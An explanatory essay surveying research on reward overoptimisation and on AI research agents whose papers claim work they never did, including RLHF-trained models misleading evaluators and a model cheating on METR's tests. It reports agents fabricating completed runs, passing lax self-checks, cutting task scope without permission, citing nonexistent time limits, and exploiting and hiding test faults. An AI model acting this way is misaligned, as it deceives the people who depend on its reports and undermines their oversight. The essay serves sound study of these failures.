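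Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels, then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and tracked its gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

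For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. α reflects the initial benefit of training, and β how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh this benefit. The curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. The table shows two examples with α = 1 and illustrative values of β.

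| d | KL divergence | True gain if β = 0.5 | True gain if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

With β = 0.5, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the whole gain has disappeared by 54.6. With β = 0.4, the peak is higher and comes at a KL divergence of 20.1.

Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. A language model can therefore be trained for longer against a larger reward model before quality declines, so the quality of a reward depends partly on compute. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model made almost no difference to where quality peaked. A laboratory that puts all its extra compute into the language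 model and none into the reward model might get little protection against overoptimisation.

Goel and colleagues also got better plans when they replaced a 4-billion-parameter grader with the 30-billion-parameter one. The share of criteria met rose from 21.7% to 23.3%, though the run with the larger grader was also longer. Removing the KL penalty then raised the share to 29.7%. In the earlier OpenAI experiments, the penalty had worked much like early stopping and had not improved the best gold score for a given KL divergence.

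Overoptimisation can happen without any training. If an agent writes many hypotheses and a reward model picks the best one, the selection favours hypotheses the model overrates. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows R(d) = d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β vary between reward models. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers (a KL divergence of about 6), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10).

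*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods well. It uses GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

All of these experiments treat one model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the further error that can arise when human judges prefer answers that only appear good. This error could be large in research, where judges often can't tell which plan will work.

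The same problem makes the decline after step 120 uncertain. The experts saw only plans from step 100, so nobody knows when human ratings would have peaked. Claude Sonnet 4 is also a poor substitute for the experts, since its overall preferences matched the expert majority on only 50% of goals (kappa 0.08, barely above chance).

### A judge trained on citations

In the rubric study, people still choose the research goal and decide whether it is novel and worth pursuing. AI graders may be especially weak at that judgment. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI-written reviews focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

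In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to recognise and propose important ideas, using citations as the measure of importance. They built 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but differed by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. About 83% of the pairs were in physics and 10% in computer science.

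The judge model read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasoned about them and predicted which had more citations. Its reward was 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. It therefore learned from a verifiable reward, although it was later used to score ideas with no known answer.

The table shows the accuracy of two judges, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Each judge compared each pair of papers in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would score about 25%.

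| Test | 4B: before | 4B: after | 30B: before | 30B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024 | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 51.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 71.1% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |
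| ICLR review scores instead of citations | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The judges did about as well on 2025 papers as on older ones. The improvement remained when Tong and colleagues used only papers that came out after the models were released, so the judges can't have simply remembered those citation counts. The evidence from biology is much weaker, because the test had only 160 pairs and the gains were five and nine more correct answers.

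The researchers also checked whether the judges had learned to recognise prestigious authors or popular topics. Both judges still gained at least 8 percentage points when the papers in a pair shared an author from the same list of computer science faculty, or had very similar abstracts. These controls reduce the influence of reputation and topic popularity, but citations still reflect attention as well as quality.

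Many of the test pairs were also easy. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The ICLR pairs came from the top and bottom 10% of submissions by rating, with a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A research agent usually has to choose between hypotheses that are much closer in quality.

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, almost as high as the larger judge. Some frontier models can therefore already predict citations quite well, so a lack of this skill is unlikely to be their main problem in research. However, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that frontier models performed close to chance in its tests of scientific judgement. It uses the record of which work fields published, and where, as its training signal.

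### Ideas trained to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge as a reward model. A second model read the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers and proposed eight follow-up ideas for each, also written as a title and abstract. For each paper, the judge compared every pair of ideas, making 28 comparisons. Each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

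GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on whether the trained model or its starting version had the better idea. The researchers also trained a version whose judge was the same 4-billion-parameter model without the citation training. The results below are for the 30-billion-parameter idea model.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Win rate, January–July 2025 papers | Win rate, August–December 2025 papers |
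|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A model no better than its starting version would win 50% of the time. On the earlier papers, the win rate was 23 points above that with the untrained judge and 31.5 points above it with the trained judge. Nearly three-quarters of the gain was therefore possible without citation data. The model may have learned to write the kind of abstract that language models in general rate as likely to be cited.

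Both versions started from the same idea model and learned by the same method, so the reward is nearly the only difference between them. Total compute also differed, because one judge had first been trained on hundreds of thousands of citation pairs. The extra gain might come from the content of those citations, or from training that made the judge more consistent. Training another judge equally long on random labels would control for compute, but not for the consistency that comes from training on a learnable task.

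The evaluation also closely resembles the reward. The three voting models were given the same prompt as the judge during training, which asked which of two papers would have more citations. They were different models from the judge, so they probably would not share all its quirks. But if the judge and the voting models all overrate ambitious wording, training would produce more of it and the votes would make that look like progress.

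Tong and colleagues defend the votes by showing that the same three models picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. That accuracy may not carry over to ideas written by a model trained to win such comparisons, just as Gao and colleagues' reward models became unreliable when other models were trained heavily against them. Real abstracts also describe finished work, whereas the idea model describes work that hasn't been done. In one published example, the idea model, before training, wrote an abstract claiming successful experiments in logical reasoning and programming for a method it had only proposed. The judge's prompt did not include an instruction to ignore results that nobody had obtained.

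### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Neither team carried out the plans or ideas, so the case for both rewards depends on how good the proposals looked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such impressions predict the quality of the finished research. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one randomly assigned idea each, all about prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19.

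The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals. All scores are out of 10.

| | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after |
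|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, but lower afterward. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant on every measure.

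Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw the results could tell when it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons and unsuitable measures that the first reviewers had overlooked. Changes to the planned experiments explain only a little of the fall. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

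The study does not show that the plans in the rubric experiment would fail, because its ideas came from an older model and covered only prompting methods. Goel and colleagues also compared one AI model's plans with another's, so if both sets scored two points lower when people carried them out, the trained model would still be ahead.

More seriously, scores given before the work mostly correlated only weakly with scores given after it. The correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the AI ideas. Experts in the rubric study were making the same kind of forecast when they said that the trained model's plans would probably lead to better results, so a lead of 0.58 points before any experiment is weak evidence of better research.

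Si and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict how well an idea will work, using papers with known results. This would reward effectiveness instead of popularity or completeness. But the training data would include few failed ideas unless researchers also recorded those, and the model would still be open to overoptimisation.

The rubric and citation rewards also score only written proposals, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations made their worst mistakes after their first results. Neither reward gives a model credit for noticing that an experiment was too small or for returning to an idea it dropped too early.

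## Papers that report work the agent never did

Experts can score a research plan just by reading it, but they need the code and logs to check a finished paper's claims about what its author did. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this check on 135 papers written by nine frontier agents. Of these, 114 failed, and about half of all 135 described work as complete when the agent had not done it.

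### The task and the rubrics

Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. For each paper, they proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published and that would deserve publication if done well. Some follow-ups required a method that beat an existing one. About half were exploratory, such as a study of how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate.

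The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task specification. The specification listed the success conditions, the files to hand in, and rules of conduct, such as the rule that every number in the agent's own paper must be traceable to a log entry. The agent had web access, no time limit, and eight data-centre GPUs for the problems that needed them. Whenever it ended its session, the scaffold restarted it with a prompt to assess its work, for up to five rounds.

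Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. The rubrics test three conditions, and a paper meets a condition only if it passes every item.

| Condition | What it requires | Papers that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | No fabricated or untraceable claims | 21 of 135 |
| Completeness | All the required files and records | 1 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | The scientist's success conditions | 0 of 135 |

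A paper can fail such a test while getting most things right. If a rubric had 30 independent items and an agent had an 84% chance of passing each, it would pass all 30 in only about 1 of 200 papers. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how many papers passed at least 90% of the items. By that measure, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met the success conditions.

The integrity failures are harder to attribute to strict marking, because six of the nine agents produced no paper that passed even 90% of the integrity items.

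| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Papers with a false claim of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 12 |
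| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 |

In 90 papers, the text did not match the code, and in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Lee and colleagues call all 114 failing papers "not honest", which is too strong, since a careless agent could also make these mistakes. The 68 papers that falsely claim work was completed are better evidence of dishonesty, though even in these the agent may not have intended to deceive.

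GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers four times, including those it wrote, which may have raised its own score. In a consistency test of 52 papers, it gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them. Scientists also reviewed some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them, and the grader agreed with all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had met its goal. But the scientists were not asked to trace claims back to the logs, so this agreement is weak evidence that the integrity check is reliable.

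### A claim written before the runs had finished

GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, worked on the question about hardware noise. The quantum method calculates a Berry phase, an angle a quantum system picks up when its conditions change slowly and then return to where they began. Before adding noise, the agent had to reproduce known results in four reference configurations.

Partway through the first run, the agent noted that the other three would follow. A few steps later, it wrote in a project file that "all four anchor configurations were run" and that it had checked them against archived results. When the first run finished, its angle was off by 2.48 radians, where the largest possible error is 3.14. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on the run that the agent did a lot of real repair work elsewhere in the project.

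### Three habits in the logs

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong, and identified three recurring behaviors. Many runs showed more than one.

Lenient self-verification appeared in 58 of the 64. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program printed "41/41", the agent trusted this result in later reviews, and the four missing experiments never ran.

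In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and did not go back to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when fitted to 80% of the data but did worse than the baseline when fitted to all the data. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also did worse on three other materials. The agent then wrote the paper around these shortfalls and checked that its records were complete.

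In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission. For example, GLM-5.3 read that an image-processing experiment called for 64 filters and estimated that six full-scale runs would take 30 hours. Although it had no deadline, it cut the filters to 16 and used fewer, smaller images.

Agents in the shadow evaluations showed the same reluctance to start again, even though they had no list of success conditions to work through. Here the scientist had already chosen the direction and written down what would count as success, so poor judgement about which questions are worth asking can't explain these failures.

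### Longer runs did not give better papers

The agents spent an average of about 14 hours on each paper. To see whether papers from longer runs scored higher, Lee and colleagues used Somers' D, which compares papers in pairs. It is 1 if the paper from the longer run always scores higher, −1 if it always scores lower, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

When different agents worked on the same problem, D was −0.32 for the scientists' rubric. Ignoring ties, this means the longer run scored higher in only about a third of pairs. The main reason is probably that some weak agents are slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 19.5 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.9 hours.

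Lee and colleagues found that running time made no detectable difference when they compared papers by the same agent (D = −0.06, 95% interval −0.26 to 0.14). But the papers were on different problems, and if harder problems take longer and also lead to worse papers, they could hide a real benefit from extra time. The comparison counts against the idea that the agents just needed longer, but it can't show what another ten hours on the same problem would have achieved.

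### How training could reward the appearance of success

Lee and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so the habits they found could have several causes. One proposed cause is that, during training, graders could not check the work and rewarded whatever looked finished.

Suppose an agent has fallen short of its goal. If it admits this, it earns a partial reward a. If it reports success, it earns 1 when the grader misses the problem and 0 when the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share d of false reports, a false report earns 1 − d on average, and it pays whenever

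1 − d > a

With a = 0.3, honesty is the better policy only if d, the share of false reports the grader catches, is more than 70%. If the developers also subtracted a penalty p for each false report caught, d would only have to be greater than (1 − a)/(1 + p), which is 35% when p = 1. The model can learn to make false reports without intending to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that earned a high reward more likely.

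If a grader can't tell whether an agent ran all its experiments or only most of them, the agent also gets no extra reward for running the rest.

### The 2024 experiment on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training against an imperfect grader can teach a model to mislead people. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the experiment is best read as a demonstration of the mechanism.

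The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to judge it and could run tests. The passage task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming task had 10, all students with Python experience. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

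For the passages, the researchers trained one model against a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

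Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were correct barely more often. The table shows how often evaluators misjudged an output, whether it was correct or wrong, and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Task and reward | All misjudgements: before | After | Wrong outputs accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
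| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Lower effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs than before. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

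Before training, the programming evaluators caught 70.4% of wrong programs. If they had been the graders in the example above, with a = 0.3, an honest report would have earned slightly more reward than a false one. After training, they caught 52.1%, and a false report would have earned more. Training against a weak grader can therefore reduce the share of errors the grader catches.

The strongest evidence that the reward was responsible is a control in which Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness. The models then gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. The programming result also shows that the effect doesn't require a reward model fitted to human preferences, because a program computed that reward using an incomplete check. A laboratory could therefore have the same problem with verifiable rewards if its tests cover only part of the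 task.

The study did not test experts who had plenty of time. Extra time would help a grader, but a research project has far more to check than a program and takes much longer to judge.

### Overselling by current models

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports similar behaviour in newer models, drawing mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In his experience, the models oversell their results, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they haven't, especially on large tasks that a program can't easily check.

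In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous operation, in which a program can do other work while it waits for a result. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

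Greenblatt found that the models usually answered the direct question correctly at once, so the information was available to them when they wrote the misleading summary. An agent that had lost track of its work should also get the direct question wrong.

He also tried to prevent early stopping. One version of his scaffold let the agent exit only after it stated that it had completed a checklist, and sometimes the agent said this without completing the checklist. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agents often called it a documented limitation or cited time constraints that did not exist. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues read, GLM-5.3 similarly held itself to an eight-hour budget that does not appear in its recorded instructions.

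Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning, because of how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He calls his account speculative, and some of his observations fit a simpler explanation. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window. If attempts that exceeded this limit failed in training, the model could have learned to stop early even if the grader never mistook bad work for good.

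*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relies on one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks and gives no counts. One commenter, who works at an AI laboratory and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned", objected to the post's tone but not to its particular claims. The discussion also includes the view that current models do not actively model their training process in order to get high reward. Even if that is true, training could still explain the behavior, because a habit that training rewarded can persist without such planning.

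Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his. False claims of completed work appeared in 9 papers from Opus 4.8 and 2 from Opus 5.5, which fits his forecast so far. He expected the problem to last longer on work that even experts find hard to judge.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

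METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
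|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out does not solve the problem, because it removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. R&D World, a news site, quotes METR as saying that none of the three figures is a robust measurement.

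These results support the broad idea that models pursue a score by any available means, as both agents in InnovationEval did when they inflated their write-ups with lucky runs. They fit less well with the idea of a single drive to look successful, which should affect both scored tasks and written reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had METR's highest cheating rate, yet it passed the integrity check more often than any agent except GPT-6 Astra. Greenblatt had also heard from others that overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex. However, the opportunities to cheat differed, since METR's tasks had hidden solutions to find and the national laboratories' problems had no known answers. Astra may also have graded another OpenAI model generously.

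### Why the shadow evaluations found less cheating

The explanation also has to account for the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and the agents kept adding caveats until their papers claimed very little. One might expect a model trained to look successful to write a bolder paper.

A difference between models can't account for this, because Opus 4.8 wrote both papers in the shadow evaluations, and all 15 papers it wrote for Lee and colleagues failed the integrity check. Chance may account for some of it. Opus 4.8 falsely claimed to have completed work in 9 of those 15 papers. At that rate, two independent papers would both be free of such claims 16% of the time.

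The definitions also differ. Kirgis and colleagues counted only deception. The integrity check counts any mismatch between the paper and the code, so an agent can fail it by forgetting to update a paragraph after changing its program. Such oversights could explain many of the mismatches, but they are a less convincing explanation for the nine papers that reported work the agent had not done.

Instructions are another possible reason, since Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers, but the agents in *Into the Unknown* also had the rules of conduct from the start. An agent may find it easier to follow an instruction to check a helper's work than a rule about its own work. Greenblatt found that a separate reviewer helped, although the worker's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer.

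The tasks may have mattered more. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had an open question and could honestly report that its ideas had failed. But the national laboratories' scientists asked for particular experiments, records and results. An agent that did only part of the work had to admit what it had left out or hide it, so it had many more opportunities to make a false claim.

Training might reward caution as well as polish. A grader can see a limitations section at a glance, but finding out whether the agent could have removed the limitation takes much more work. Adding a caveat is then another way to satisfy a grader, and it takes far less effort than repeating an experiment.

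One of Opus 4.8's plasma-physics papers combines the two. To save computation, the agent used a smaller version of a simulation, which had to reproduce published results within a set tolerance. The smaller simulation failed at two of the four test points. The agent reported this in the paper and called the reason for the failure "instructive enough to be worth more than the test". It did not repair the simulation, and it wrote in its final review that all verification checks had passed.

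If both boasting and hedging count as evidence that agents are trained to look successful, almost any paper fits that explanation. A better test is whether the agents' mistakes mostly favour them. They should if training is the cause, whereas agents that lose track of long projects should also make mistakes that count against them, such as leaving out experiments they completed. The integrity check counted only false or unsupported claims, so its totals can't distinguish between the two explanations. But Lee and colleagues have published the agents' logs, which other researchers could use to count the omissions.
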